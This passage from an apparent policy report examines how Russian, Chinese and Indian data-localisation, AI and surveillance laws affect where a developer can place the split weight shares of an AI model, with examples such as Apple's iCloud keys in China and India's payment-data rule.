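Article 6 distinguishes "sovereign" models, which are entirely Russian, from "national" models, which may build on openly licensed foreign components. Developers of either can get state support and easier access to training data. In return, they must process users' requests and store data in data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies.

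The requirement to process requests in Russia appears in Denuo's summary and in Госдума's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), the Duma's own announcement. In Российская газета's *Григоренко* (2026), the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko also states that both classes must store and process data on Russian territory. AEB's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a memo by the law firm Firm.One published by the Association of European Businesses, mentions the storage of data sets in Russian-owned centres but not the processing of requests, so it could suggest that only storage matters.

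Thotahewage and Tarasenko compare the article with the personal data law and conclude that the two apply in parallel. The table extends their comparison to a deployment with three hosts and a threshold of two.

| | Personal data law, Article 18(5) | AI law, Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone collecting Russian citizens' personal data | Developers that want sovereign or national status |
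| Data covered | Personal data of Russian citizens | Any data, from any user |
| What must happen in Russia | Recording, storage and related operations during collection | Processing of requests and storage of data |
| Who may own the data centre | Anyone | A Russian-controlled company |
| Processing abroad | Possible after notice to the regulator | Not possible |
| Can a foreign developer comply? | Yes | No |
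| Weight shares on servers in Russia | 0 | 3 |

As with any processing rule, a higher threshold or more hosts wouldn't rescue the deployment in the last column.

### Why a foreign developer cannot qualify

The developer must be a company controlled by the Russian state, a regional or local authority, a Russian citizen with no other nationality, or someone they control. The published summaries disagree about the ownership test. Thotahewage and Tarasenko put it at 50 percent or more of the company's capital. AEB's memo, which follows the statutory definition most closely, puts it at more than 50 percent of the votes, held directly or indirectly. Denuo and Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) give the same figure, so it is the one to plan with. A joint venture split equally between a Russian and a foreign partner would pass the first test and fail the second.

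Denuo points out that a foreign company can still take a minority stake in a venture that later obtains the status. The stake doesn't let it bring in a secret model. A sovereign model's Russian developer must control every stage of development and be able to reproduce all of it, including the training and the initial coefficients. A national model can include foreign components only under an open licence. Open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen fit this description, but their weights are already public, so splitting them would not keep the weights secret.

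Draft implementing rules would go further. ПРАЙМ's *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026), a news agency report of 27 November, describes the package, which the digital ministry has published for public discussion. Russian companies would have to create national models and train them in Russia. Each developer would have to control its model's essential characteristics independently and be free to retrain it, even if that changes what the model does. To do this, a developer would need either the complete weights or the power to command every host. The Russian government could therefore reach the model through one company, however many hosts hold the shares.

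Both classes of model must also pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government sets the procedure. Testers who only ask the model questions learn little about its weights, but inspecting the model itself could give the state a copy.

### Which uses the government can reserve

The law doesn't ban foreign models. According to Meduza, Grigorenko has said that businesses will keep the right to choose their own technology. But the government can name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. In those cases, a foreign developer loses the customer no matter where the shares of its model are located.

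Officials have described these cases more broadly over time. The law's explanatory note refers to sensitive areas such as state information systems. Grigorenko's office said in June that critical infrastructure would come first. By late November, digital minister Maksut Shadaev wanted the favoured models to have priority in education, healthcare, government and critical infrastructure (Церковный, 2026, *Шадаев*). He expected Russia to register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027. Priority is weaker than an exclusive right, so a hospital might still be able to choose a foreign model. ПРАЙМ's report on the draft rules covers the two statuses and access to state data but does not list reserved uses.

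The law firms also disagree about when the rules start. Thotahewage and Tarasenko write that the main provisions take effect on 1 September 2026, and the government's powers, including the power to reserve uses, on 1 March 2027. Pepeliaev Group writes that all the provisions on sovereign and national models take effect on the later date. The ministry gives 1 March 2027 for the main provisions, which fits Shadaev's plan to register models that spring. On either reading, 1 March 2027 is the date that matters to a foreign developer, because the government can't reserve a use before then.

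Parliament may change the rules again. When the law passed, Duma chairman Vyacheslav Volodin said deputies would have to return to its main provisions before the end of 2026. AEB's memo also describes proposed amendments that would treat developing, introducing or selling AI technology as a strategic activity. Foreign investors would then need government approval for deals with the companies involved, which would be another obstacle for a developer hoping to put a foreign-owned host in Russia.

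### The exemption until 2032

According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko's summary, information systems that incorporate a large model created or operating by 1 March 2027 are exempt until 1 September 2032 from the duty to use only favoured models. The exemption applies only if data is processed and stored in Russia.

A foreign developer can meet this condition, since the summary mentions neither Russian ownership of the data centre nor Russian control of the developer. But every host that processes a request would have to be in Russia, which gives the government all three shares. The exemption is therefore more dangerous to a foreign developer's weights than Article 6, which shuts the developer out and leaves its shares abroad.

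Suppose a Russian hospital uses a foreign model through the Moscow database described earlier, and the government reserves hospital work for sovereign and national models. The developer can end the contract and keep its weights safe, or move its hosts to Russia and keep the hospital as a customer for up to five and a half years. If the state has a hypothetical 10 percent chance per year of seizing the weights, the chance of losing them over that period is about 44 percent. At 2 percent per year, the chance is still more than 10 percent.

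The exposure may be limited to an old model. The exemption refers to models that exist by 1 March 2027, so a version released in 2029 probably wouldn't qualify. The developer could leave the old version in Russia and keep newer weights elsewhere, and by 2032 the old weights would be worth much less to a thief. If officials treated each update as part of the same exempt system, the hospital would want the updates, and every new version the developer sent to Russia would also be at risk.

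The personal data law lets a developer keep every share of its model abroad, so it doesn't need to move any of them unless the government reserves its customer's use for AI that processes requests in Russia. Moving the shares to Moscow before then could hand over the weights to protect a contract that wasn't at risk.

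## China: local storage, registration of AI services and custody of keys

China, like Russia, requires some companies to store data in the country but usually lets them process it abroad if they follow its transfer rules. A foreign developer could in theory serve Chinese customers while keeping every weight share outside China, but the rules on AI registration, online content and cloud licences make this impractical for a service open to the public. Once the shares are on Chinese servers, police and security agencies can demand help from every host. Apple faced a similar problem with the encryption keys for its iCloud storage service. It first kept the keys abroad and later moved them to China.

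### Who must store data in the mainland

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, applies its storage duty to operators of "critical information infrastructure". *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists telecommunications, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government. The category also covers any other system whose failure could severely endanger national security or the public interest. It would probably include a power grid or a large bank but not a chain of furniture shops.

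Critical operators must store in mainland China the personal information and "important data" that they collect or generate there. They can provide it to someone abroad only if their business truly needs this and the transfer passes a security assessment. This duty was Article 37 of the 2017 text of the Cybersecurity Law and became Article 39 when amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. The current Article 37 requires a national security review when critical operators buy network products or services that may affect national security. These could include a foreign AI model.

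The Cybersecurity Law amendments increased penalties but did not change companies' duties, according to *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A critical operator that fails to protect its systems can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million), ten times the old maximum, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

Article 40 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) extends the duty to store personal information in the mainland to other companies that handle more than an amount set by the regulator. Article 36 applies the same duty to government bodies. Companies below the threshold have no general storage duty, but they need a legal route for sending personal information abroad. They can pass a security assessment, obtain certification or sign a standard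 contract with the foreign recipient. They must also identify the recipient to the people whose data they send and get those people's separate consent.

The Data Security Law, also from 2021, subjects companies outside critical infrastructure to the controls on exporting important data as well, but it doesn't require them to keep all their data in China.

| Who holds the data | Must they store it in the mainland? | How they can send it abroad |
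|---|---|---|
| Most companies | No | Contract, certification or assessment, unless exempt |
| Companies above the regulator's threshold | Yes, personal information | Security assessment, unless exempt |
| Critical infrastructure operators | Yes, personal information and important data | Security assessment, unless exempt |
| Government bodies | Yes, personal information | Security assessment |

These duties all govern where a company stores data, not where it runs a model, so a company can keep its records in Shanghai and send a request to three foreign hosts if it has a legal route for the transfer. CSET's translator explains that Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan count as abroad for this purpose because the statute's term for Chinese territory means only the mainland.

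### What the 2024 relaxation allows

On 22 March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, eased the transfer rules, mainly by adding exemptions from the three routes, as Inside Privacy's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows* (2024) explains. Legal60's *China Releases New Regulation On Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2024) describes the exemption most useful to a small AI service. A company that isn't a critical operator can send abroad the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people a year, as long as none of it is sensitive.

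The limit is on the number of people whose information is sent abroad, and one request can describe several people. If each of a service's 60,000 users names a different acquaintance, the service has sent information about 120,000 people abroad.

The exclusion of sensitive information is a bigger obstacle. The Personal Information Protection Law treats medical information, financial accounts and anything about a child under 14 as sensitive. A service that sends one patient's letter abroad therefore needs a standard contract or certification, and once it has sent sensitive information about 10,000 people in a year, it needs a security assessment. A developer can tell users not to paste in medical letters, but some will anyway.

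The relaxation therefore helps a company with a narrow use for the model, such as a factory translating its machine manuals, but does little for a hospital.

### The proposed duty for large companies

In November 2025 the regulator proposed rules for large online platforms. CMS's *China issues Draft Rules on Personal Information Protection for Large Online Platforms* (2025) describes these as platforms with more than 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users. The regulator later merged this draft with another and widened it to cover "large personal information processors". The new text, which Xinhua carried on 7 August 2026, covers companies that handle the personal information of more than 10 million people. Its criteria also include how important their services are and how much they affect national security and the economy. The regulator would publish a list of these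 companies, so a developer could check whether a customer was on it.

The consultation closed on 7 September. In *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026), another law firm, Reed Smith, expected the regulator to adopt the rules soon.

Article 13 of the draft would require these companies to store in the mainland the personal information they collect and generate there. Article 14 would require the data centre to be in the mainland, and either the legal representative or the actual controller of the company managing it to be a Chinese national. Because one of the two is enough, a foreign-owned data centre could apparently qualify if its managing company appointed a Chinese legal representative. Both China and the foreign parent company's government could then reach a share of the model held there.

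The draft still allows transfers abroad and, on Reed Smith's reading, keeps the 2024 exemptions, so it wouldn't by itself bring any weight share into China. The penalties are more worrying because, by Reed Smith's account, regulators could order a company that fails to correct violations to entrust its processing of personal information to a qualifying third-party data centre. If the order covered requests to an AI model, a company that had faced only a storage rule would have to process those requests in that data centre, and every working share would have to move there too.

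### Why foreign inference is still impractical

MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that China doesn't expressly prohibit foreign AI services. But registration is an obstacle. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. Only an entity based in China can file, so a foreign developer needs a local subsidiary or partner. That gives officials local staff to threaten, as Russia's 2021 law does.

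MoFo Tech describes approval for Chinese developers as essentially tied to local data, local algorithms and local models. This is a law firm's summary of practice, so it doesn't prove that a regulator would reject a model solely because its weights were stored in Zurich, but a developer would be unwise to build a business that depends on approval for such a model.

A developer might not avoid registration by offering its service under a Chinese company's name. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies that build public services on someone else's model were to use one that had already been registered, so the Chinese partner would also need the developer's model to be registered.

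Content rules conflict with multi-party inference. The provider of a public AI service must stop its model from producing illegal content, and network operators must delete prohibited material that their users publish, keep records and report it. In the split system described earlier, only the user's device sees the complete answer, so the provider would need a server that can read answers in order to check them. That server could run a separate filtering model that needs less computation, and it could hold none of the secret weights. The content rules therefore don't require the developer to expose its main model, but they do take away the user's privacy, as the Moscow database would.

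The state can block an overseas service that doesn't comply. Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law requires the authorities to have prohibited information from abroad blocked, and the 2023 measures provide for similar action against foreign AI services. A developer can't sell a reliable service if the connection to its hosts may be cut without warning.

A developer that responds by moving its hosts to China can't freely choose who runs them. According to Amnesty International, Chinese legislation from 2017 requires Chinese companies to operate cloud services, so foreign firms must lease server space or form joint ventures with local partners. Amazon and Microsoft offer cloud services in China through Chinese operators. A pilot scheme that began in 2024 lifts foreign ownership limits on data-centre companies in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. The scheme may change who owns the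 machines, but they remain in mainland China.

Selling to businesses is easier, because services that aren't open to the public avoid many of these rules. MoFo Tech says foreign providers prefer this approach, and it's also the best one for split weights. A Chinese manufacturer that isn't a critical operator could send its requests to hosts abroad under a standard contract. MoFo Tech also suggests running "key technical functions" in China, but a developer who did this would have to make sure the local part contained a filter or a database and none of the secret weights. Another suggestion is a separate product for China, which a later section examines using the example of Apple's China-specific AI model.

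### What the state can demand from several hosts

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support and assistance to police and national security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The duty applies to ordinary companies as well as critical ones. Three hosts in the mainland would each be a network operator, so each would owe this assistance separately.

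Article 35 of China Daily's English version of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires the organisations and individuals concerned to cooperate when police or security agencies need data for the same purposes. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. A weight share fits that definition even if it reveals nothing about any person.

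Neither article limits how many companies an agency can approach in one investigation, so it could ask all three hosts for their shares. If they refused, it might ask for technical help running the model instead.

Other laws widen these duties. The Counterterrorism Law of 2015 requires internet companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption in terrorism cases. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep what they learn about it secret. A host that has handed over its share may therefore be unable to warn the developer. Cooley's *China releases multiple key draft cyber and data security regulations* (2025) also lists draft measures on police inspections of cyberspace, published in November 2025.

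Chinese law places some formal limits on government access. The Data Security Law requires agencies to complete "strict approval formalities" before they obtain data, and the Cybersecurity Law requires supervising officials to keep trade secrets confidential. A developer could argue that an agency seeking a foreign company's model for a Chinese competitor was acting outside its lawful purposes, but the developer would have to find someone willing to hear the argument. Amnesty International says a company in this position has few viable ways, if any, to challenge a request for user data in a criminal investigation. As a human rights organisation, Amnesty has reason to emphasise the danger, but the statutes it relies on are as broad as it describes.

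No public case shows China using these powers to obtain an AI model's weights from several hosts. The legal power is still clear enough for a planner to count all three shares as within China's reach. Splitting the model adds very little protection if that protection depends on the developer correctly predicting how officials will behave.

### How Apple's iCloud keys moved to China

On 12 July 2017, six weeks after the Cybersecurity Law took effect, Apple signed a cooperation agreement with the government of Guizhou, a province in southwestern China. Under the agreement, a state-owned company, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, would operate iCloud for users in mainland China. The service started on 28 February 2018, according to Liu's *Chairman of Apple's Sole iCloud Operator in China Is Probed by Regulators* (2025). Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) presents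 Apple's data centre in Guizhou as a response to the law's local storage requirement.

Apple told its users about the transfer in January 2018 and promised to create no backdoors. In Cryptography Engineering's *Apple in China*, the cryptographer Matthew Green replied that Apple had left out the most important fact, which was who would hold the keys. Apple already stored most iCloud files as encrypted blocks on Amazon, Google and Microsoft servers, and those companies couldn't read the files without keys that Apple controlled. Guizhou-Cloud might also store only encrypted blocks, with the keys still in the United States. Green doubted that Chinese police would accept this, since they would have to ask Apple in California to read anything. Apple could also make every Chinese account unreadable by erasing the keys.

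Apple said it would control the keys, but Amnesty International reported in February 2018 that Apple would store Chinese users' keys in China instead of the United States. Even with full control over who used a key, Apple could still have to hand it over, because the key and the people looking after it were now subject to Chinese orders. Amnesty considered it all but inevitable that Apple would have to provide decrypted data when a request complied with Chinese law.

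The *New York Times* published an investigation of the arrangement on 17 May 2021. Hackett (2021) summarises the findings in a *Fortune* newsletter, *Apple's unholy compromises in China*. Chinese state employees handled the servers that held customers' emails, photos, contacts and locations. Apple had kept the keys abroad but eventually had to move them to China. It had also changed its user agreement to make Guizhou-Cloud the legal owner of Chinese customers' data. The *Times* described this as a legal shield from American law, which might otherwise have stopped Apple from giving the data to Chinese authorities.

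China had also apparently refused to let Apple protect the keys with its usual hardware, made by the French company Thales. Apple instead built its own device from an old version of its iPhone software and inexpensive Apple TV hardware. Hackett considers several possible explanations: Chinese officials distrusted the French device, wanted something easier to break into, or objected to foreign technology in general. The *Times* leaned towards the second.

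Apple replied that it had "never compromised the security of our users or their data" in China or elsewhere, and that its Chinese data centres had its latest and most sophisticated protections. It also said it was trying to offer the best user experience without breaking the rules.

The findings showed that the Chinese state was well placed to get the data, but not that officials had secretly taken keys or read accounts. The theory about the hardware is inferred from a rejected product. Officials may not have needed to break in, because Chinese users had agreed to terms that let their data go to law enforcement when the law required it, so an agency could ask for it openly.

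Guizhou-Cloud is also a poor example of an independent host. Liu reports that its chairman, Xu Hao, had been vice mayor of the provincial capital, and that in September 2025 the provincial government was investigating him for alleged violations of discipline and law. Nothing in the report connects the investigation to iCloud. But because the government owns the host and can detain its chairman, it can put pressure on him without relying on a cybersecurity law.

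### Counting the shares

An encrypted file and its key work like two weight shares with a threshold of two, because no one can read the file without both. When the file was in Guizhou and the key was in the United States, the Chinese government could reach only the file. Once Apple moved the key to China, the government could reach both, although the encryption was as strong as before.

The same count works for a split model. The table keeps the assumptions of the earlier count by country, including a threshold of two.

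| Arrangement | Shares China can reach | Are the weights out of its reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hosts in the United States, Japan and Switzerland, with the customer's database in China | 0 | Yes |
| The same, but with a Hong Kong host in place of the Japanese one | 1 | Yes |
| Hosts in the mainland, Hong Kong and Switzerland | 2 | No |
| Three hosts abroad, two of them owned by Chinese cloud companies | 2 | No |
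| Three rival hosts in the mainland | 3 | No |

A cautious planner should count a share held in Hong Kong as within China's reach. The storage rules treat Hong Kong as abroad, so a lawyer might approve it as a foreign location. But the national security law that Beijing imposed on the city in 2020 set up a central government security office there, which can take over some cases. A share on a Chinese cloud company's server in Singapore should also count as within China's reach, because the parent company has to support Chinese intelligence work.

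China has less power over an independent foreign host. The amended Cybersecurity Law allows sanctions, including asset freezes, against organisations abroad that seriously endanger China's cybersecurity. Greenberg Traurig knew of no announced investigation or penalty against a company outside China. Refusing to hand over a weight share also isn't obviously an attack on China's cybersecurity.

China also forbids anyone from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval, under Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law. An American court could therefore order an American company to hand over a share stored on its host in Shanghai while Chinese law forbids the company from complying without that approval. The company might obey either country, so the share still counts as within reach of both.

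The iCloud case is another reason to count the shares China could reach in the future as well as those it can reach now. Suppose a developer puts one host in Shanghai and two abroad. China can reach only one share, so the deployment passes. Two years later, when the service has millions of Chinese users, a regulator makes its licence conditional on moving the other two hosts to the mainland. Hackett reports that China brought Apple $55 billion, about a fifth of its revenue, when the *Times* investigation appeared. A company with that much revenue at stake would have a strong reason to comply.

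The developer can still refuse at that point without losing the model. It can shut down the Shanghai host, split the weights again with new random numbers and have the foreign hosts delete their old shares, which makes anything left in Shanghai useless. After a second share reaches the mainland, withdrawing no longer protects the model, because the state may already have copied both shares.

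## India: strict rules for payments and a reserve power over other data

India requires companies to store payment data in the country, but it lets them process that data abroad if they delete the foreign copy within a day. Its general privacy law, most of which takes effect in May 2027, also allows transfers abroad unless the government restricts them. A developer can therefore serve most Indian customers with every weight share outside the country. But the government has kept the power to confine chosen data to India. If it did this for requests to an AI model, all the working shares would have to move there.

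### Payment data must come home within a day

The payment rule comes from *Storage of Payment System Data*, a direction that the Reserve Bank of India issued on 6 April 2018. It gave companies that run payment systems six months to store all their payment data "in a system only in India". The central bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the data, including whatever the companies' vendors held. If a payment had a foreign leg, as when someone uses an Indian card in a Paris shop, companies could also store the data on that leg abroad.

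The direction didn't mention processing abroad, as Scroll.in's *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India* points out. The central bank addressed this on 26 June 2019 in answers to common questions, also titled *Storage of Payment System Data*. It wrote that there is "no bar on processing of payment transactions outside India", but that the data should then be "deleted from the systems abroad and brought back to India" within "one business day or 24 hours from payment processing, whichever is earlier". For a payment processed on a Friday evening, the 24 hours run out first, so the company can't wait until Monday.

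The answers define payment data broadly, to include names, phone numbers, national identity numbers, account details, PINs, one-time passwords, and the amount and time of each payment. The direction also covers transactions that go through vendors, although the licensed payment company is responsible for compliance. An AI developer that sells fraud checks to a bank would therefore have to follow the rule through its contract with the bank.

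The payments rule is a storage rule with an unusually strict ban on foreign copies. Multi-party inference fits it well, because the hosts don't need to keep a request after answering it.

### One fraud check

Suppose a shopper in Pune buys a phone online for 8,000 rupees at 10:00 on a Tuesday. Her bank uses a fraud model whose developer has one host each in the United States, Japan and Switzerland, with a threshold of two. The check could work like this:

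1. The bank's server in Mumbai records the payment. It turns the amount, merchant, time, device and customer's recent spending into a few hundred numbers.
2. The server splits each number into random-looking pieces and sends a set of pieces to each host.
3. The hosts run the model together and return their pieces of a risk score.
4. The Mumbai server combines the pieces, finds a 4 percent chance of fraud and approves the payment. It stores the score in India.
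5. Each host deletes its pieces of the payment and the score, by 10:00 on Wednesday at the latest. It keeps its weight share.

The hosts can keep the weight shares abroad because those shares aren't information about a payment. India can't reach any of them through the Mumbai server. It's less clear whether the score counts as payment information, but the central bank's definition covers information that companies process as part of a payment instruction, so a cautious developer would delete the foreign copy of the score too.

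The Reserve Bank of India's answers don't mention fraud checks. A check that decides whether a payment goes through is naturally part of processing it, but a review of last month's payments may not be. For related work such as handling disputed charges, the Reserve Bank lets companies consult the data stored in India but doesn't let them keep a copy abroad for the length of the dispute period. It doesn't explain whether a company could send records of old payments abroad again for a new analysis. Until it clarifies this, a developer could use its foreign hosts only for live payments. The developer couldn't build up an archive of Indian payments abroad to train the next version of the model.

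Speed may be a bigger obstacle than the law. If the model needs 40 rounds of messages and each round takes 150 milliseconds, the check takes at least six seconds, a long time for a shopper to wait. If the hosts are closer together and each round takes 50 milliseconds, the check takes at least two seconds. A bank might ask the developer to move all three hosts to India for speed alone.

The central bank tightened a separate rule on card numbers on 27 November 2026, when it merged 25 circulars into one set of directions. According to Business Standard's *RBI consolidates card payment rules, reinforces safeguards on tokenisation* (2026), only card issuers and card networks may store actual card data for payments made without the physical card. Other companies must delete what they have, except the last four digits and the issuer's name. If an online payment company runs the fraud check instead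 of the bank, it should give the model a token that stands in for the card number. The newspaper's list of subjects covered by the merged circulars includes security, tokens and fees, but not the location of payment data.

### The ban on new Mastercard customers

On 14 July 2021 the central bank barred Mastercard from adding new Indian customers to its card network from 22 July. It said Mastercard still hadn't complied with the 2018 direction despite having had considerable time and adequate opportunity. Existing cardholders could keep using their cards. The central bank lifted the ban on 16 June 2022, after finding Mastercard's compliance satisfactory. American Express and Diners Club faced similar bans in 2021.

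The bans are good evidence that India enforces the storage rule against large foreign companies, even when its own banks have to find another network for new cards. They are weaker evidence about AI hosts, because the central bank was punishing companies for where they stored data. It hasn't publicly tested a case in which a company processed payments on foreign servers and deleted the data on time.

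The Reserve Bank of India can still impose such penalties. Its *Master Directions on Authorisation to operate a Payment System* (2026), issued on 15 June, let it restrict a payment company's operations or revoke its licence if the company breaks the licence conditions. A company that loses its licence may have to wait a year to reapply. The new directions repeal six older documents, but not the 2018 storage direction.

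After the Mastercard ban, a bank may require more than the law does. Mastercard announced in 2019 that it would build a centre in India to process Indian payments, although the central bank's answers that year allowed processing abroad. A contract that requires the fraud model to run in India has the same effect on the weight shares as a law requiring local processing. A developer should show the bank's lawyers the 2019 answers before agreeing to such a term.

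### Where Indian rules bind processing

India's securities regulator goes further than the central bank. Its March 2023 framework for cloud services requires brokers, exchanges and other regulated firms to keep and process their cloud data within India's legal boundaries. The regulator said it wanted to preserve its powers of search and seizure. A broker that sends client records to an AI model in the cloud would need every host running the model to be in India, where the regulator or the police can reach it. In December 2024 the regulator suspended a localization clause in a separate cybersecurity framework, so a broker needs to know which framework applies to its system.

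The government's terms for approved cloud providers similarly require both the data and the services that departments buy to stay in India. A developer can't serve these customers from foreign hosts without an exception.

### What the 2023 privacy law allows

Earlier drafts of India's privacy law were much stricter. A 2018 draft would have required companies to keep a copy of all personal data in India and to process "critical" personal data only there. The government withdrew a later version in August 2022. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, which became law in August 2023, dropped the general duty to keep a copy in India.

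Section 16 lets the government restrict transfers of personal data to countries that it names, according to the text reproduced in lawx.in's *Section 16 of The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*. Stricter Indian laws on transfers remain in force, so the payment rule still applies. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a legal guide, calls Section 16's approach a negative list because companies can send data to any country that isn't on it. In Deccan Chronicle's *DPDP Act Allows Free Overseas Transfer of Data* (June 2026), the privacy lawyer Dhruv Kaushal pointed out that the law hadn't named any such countries. The same article argued that India should make large foreign technology companies store data in the country.

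If India restricted transfers to one of the developer's three host countries, that host could no longer help answer Indian requests. Because running the model takes at least three servers, the developer would have to split the weights again and give a share to a host in a fourth country. A developer that wants hosts under rival governments might pair an American host with a Chinese one, but this would be risky in India, because the government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020 and China would be an obvious candidate for a list of restricted countries.

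Rule 15 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) also lets the government set conditions on making personal data available to foreign states and bodies they control. Splitting requests could help a developer meet such conditions, because a foreign government that seized one host would get only random-looking pieces.

The rules take effect in stages:

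| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions and the rules on the data protection board |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, which handle users' permissions for them |
| 13 May 2027 | Security, record-keeping, transfers abroad and the extra duties of large data handlers |

The last two dates come from Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*, and MYND Integrated Solutions' *Section 16* gives the same date in May for the Act's transfer provision. The government's Press Information Bureau dates the rules to 14 November 2025, a day later than the official gazette does, so the earlier dates are safer for planning. Until May 2027, rules from 2011 let companies send sensitive personal data abroad if the recipient protects it equally well and either the person consents or a contract requires the transfer.

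### The power to keep chosen data in India

Rule 13(4) poses the greatest legal risk to a general-purpose service. It applies to "significant data fiduciaries", companies that the government designates based on factors such as the amount and sensitivity of the personal data they handle and their possible effect on national security. The company behind a popular chatbot would be a plausible candidate. A government committee recommends which personal data these companies should keep in India. The companies must then ensure that the data the government specifies "is not transferred outside the territory of India".

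The rule has no effect on a company until the government has designated the company and specified the data. It then works as a processing rule. If the government specified health data, for example, a designated chatbot company couldn't send a patient's letter to hosts in Tokyo and Zurich, even briefly. It would have to process the letter in India, with every working share of the model there.

The ban also covers traffic data about the flow of the personal data, such as when someone sent a message and from which address. A foreign host that receives a piece of a letter directly from the patient's phone also learns the phone's network address and the time. Sending the pieces through a relay in India would hide the address, but the developer would still have to defend the argument that the random-looking pieces aren't personal data.

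The IT ministry kept this power after a public consultation that drew 6,915 comments, according to the Press Information Bureau. The government is unlikely to give it up before May 2027.

### A year of logs

Rule 8(3) of the 2025 rules also affects split models, even when every host is abroad. It requires companies to keep personal data, traffic data and other logs of their processing for at least a year, mainly so that the state can ask for them. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gives the example of a company that must ensure its cloud provider keeps the data and logs too. The hosts of a split model do similar work, so each would probably have to keep its pieces of every request for at least a year.

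This weakens users' privacy. If hosts keep their pieces, a government that later gains control of all the hosts can read a year's worth of old requests. Deleting the pieces after answering would prevent this.

Badly designed logs could also expose the weights. If they record the masked weight and every server's share of the random number that masks it, anyone who collects all the logs can recover the weight, as a dealer could, even after the servers delete their weight shares. The logs should therefore record only the request, the answer and details such as times and addresses, and leave out the random numbers and intermediate results. Nothing in the rule's wording suggests that regulators need more.

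This is more urgent for payment data because the central bank requires foreign hosts to delete it within 24 hours, so the year-long copy would have to be in India. If all three hosts sent complete logs to storage in Mumbai, the Indian government could rebuild the weights without accessing any server that held a weight share.

### Orders under section 69

Section 69 of the Information Technology Act 2000 lets the national and state governments order the interception, monitoring or decryption of information on any computer. The grounds include national security, public order and the investigation of any offence. Whoever is in charge of the computer must give access to it, help with decryption or hand over the stored information. Anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

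The power is broad enough to cover weight shares, which are information on a computer. Rules from 2009 define decryption as turning unintelligible information into intelligible information by a formula or algorithm, and adding up shares fits that description. Under the rules, a company has to decrypt only information that it encrypted or whose key it controls. This limit could protect a single host from an order to rebuild the model if it can't do so, but the host would still have to hand over its own share. If all three hosts were in India, officials could send an order to each.

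Under the rules, orders normally need approval from the national home secretary or a state home secretary, and a committee of senior officials reviews them. No judge has to approve the orders. Hosts must keep them confidential, so the lack of any reported order for a model's weights is weak evidence that none exists.

India's large outsourcing industry can extend this power abroad. Many foreign companies employ engineers in Bengaluru or Hyderabad to run servers in other countries. If any of these engineers can log into the foreign hosts that hold the shares, Indian officials could order them to retrieve the shares. The developer should therefore ask where each host's administrators work.

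India can also be a useful place for one share of a model that serves other countries. According to Chambers, the privacy law exempts Indian companies from its core duties when they process foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign client. An Indian host could help answer Japanese users' requests under such a contract, and the Indian government could reach only that host's share.

### AI companies' offers in India

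AI companies sell local storage and local inference (running the model in India) as separate services. OpenAI began offering storage in India in May 2025 to business, education and developer customers. With local storage alone, a customer's files and conversations can stay in India while the model's weights stay abroad.

Companies have also announced plans to run models in India. Google said in July 2025 that it would process requests to its Gemini 2.5 Flash model there. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would do the same for its Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365 by the end of the year. In February 2026 OpenAI and the Tata Group, an Indian conglomerate, announced a deal for data-centre capacity in India that could run OpenAI's models. Companies tend to extend these services one model at a time, so a customer should check the terms for the model it plans to use.

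None of these announcements mentioned splitting the weights, so an Indian order to one operator could be enough to obtain a whole model. A bank that only needs to comply with the payment-data direction can store its records in India and send its requests abroad, so it has no legal reason to ask for local inference.

### Counting the shares

The table covers a setup with three independent hosts and a threshold of two. In this setup, unless otherwise noted, nobody in India can log into the foreign servers, and the hosts' logs leave out the random numbers.

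| Use | Where the hosts can be | Shares India can reach | Are the weights out of its reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud check on a live card payment | Abroad, if they delete the payment data within 24 hours | 0 | Yes |
| Consumer chatbot | Abroad, outside any restricted country | 0 | Yes |
| The same chatbot, with one host in Mumbai | One in India, two abroad | 1 | Yes |
| The same chatbot, with all hosts abroad but an engineer in India who can log into two of them | Abroad | 2 | No |
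| Chatbot requests containing data that Rule 13(4) keeps in India | India | 3 | No |
| Broker's client records in the cloud | India | 3 | No |

Payments pass the test despite the stricter storage rule, because the central bank explicitly allows processing abroad. General consumer use passes too, but the government can change that result for a large service with a single notification. A committee must first recommend which data to keep in India, so the developer may get some warning. It could use that time to build a filter that rejects the affected requests, and keep answering the others from abroad.

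## Other countries, and rules for banking, health and government work

India lets banks check payments on foreign servers but requires brokers to keep the whole computation in India. Rules also vary within many other countries. General data laws tend to govern storage or transfers, which can allow shares of a model's weights to be kept abroad, but rules for banks, health records and government work more often cover computation too. Cullen International found specific transfer rules for finance or health in most of the 14 jurisdictions it compared.

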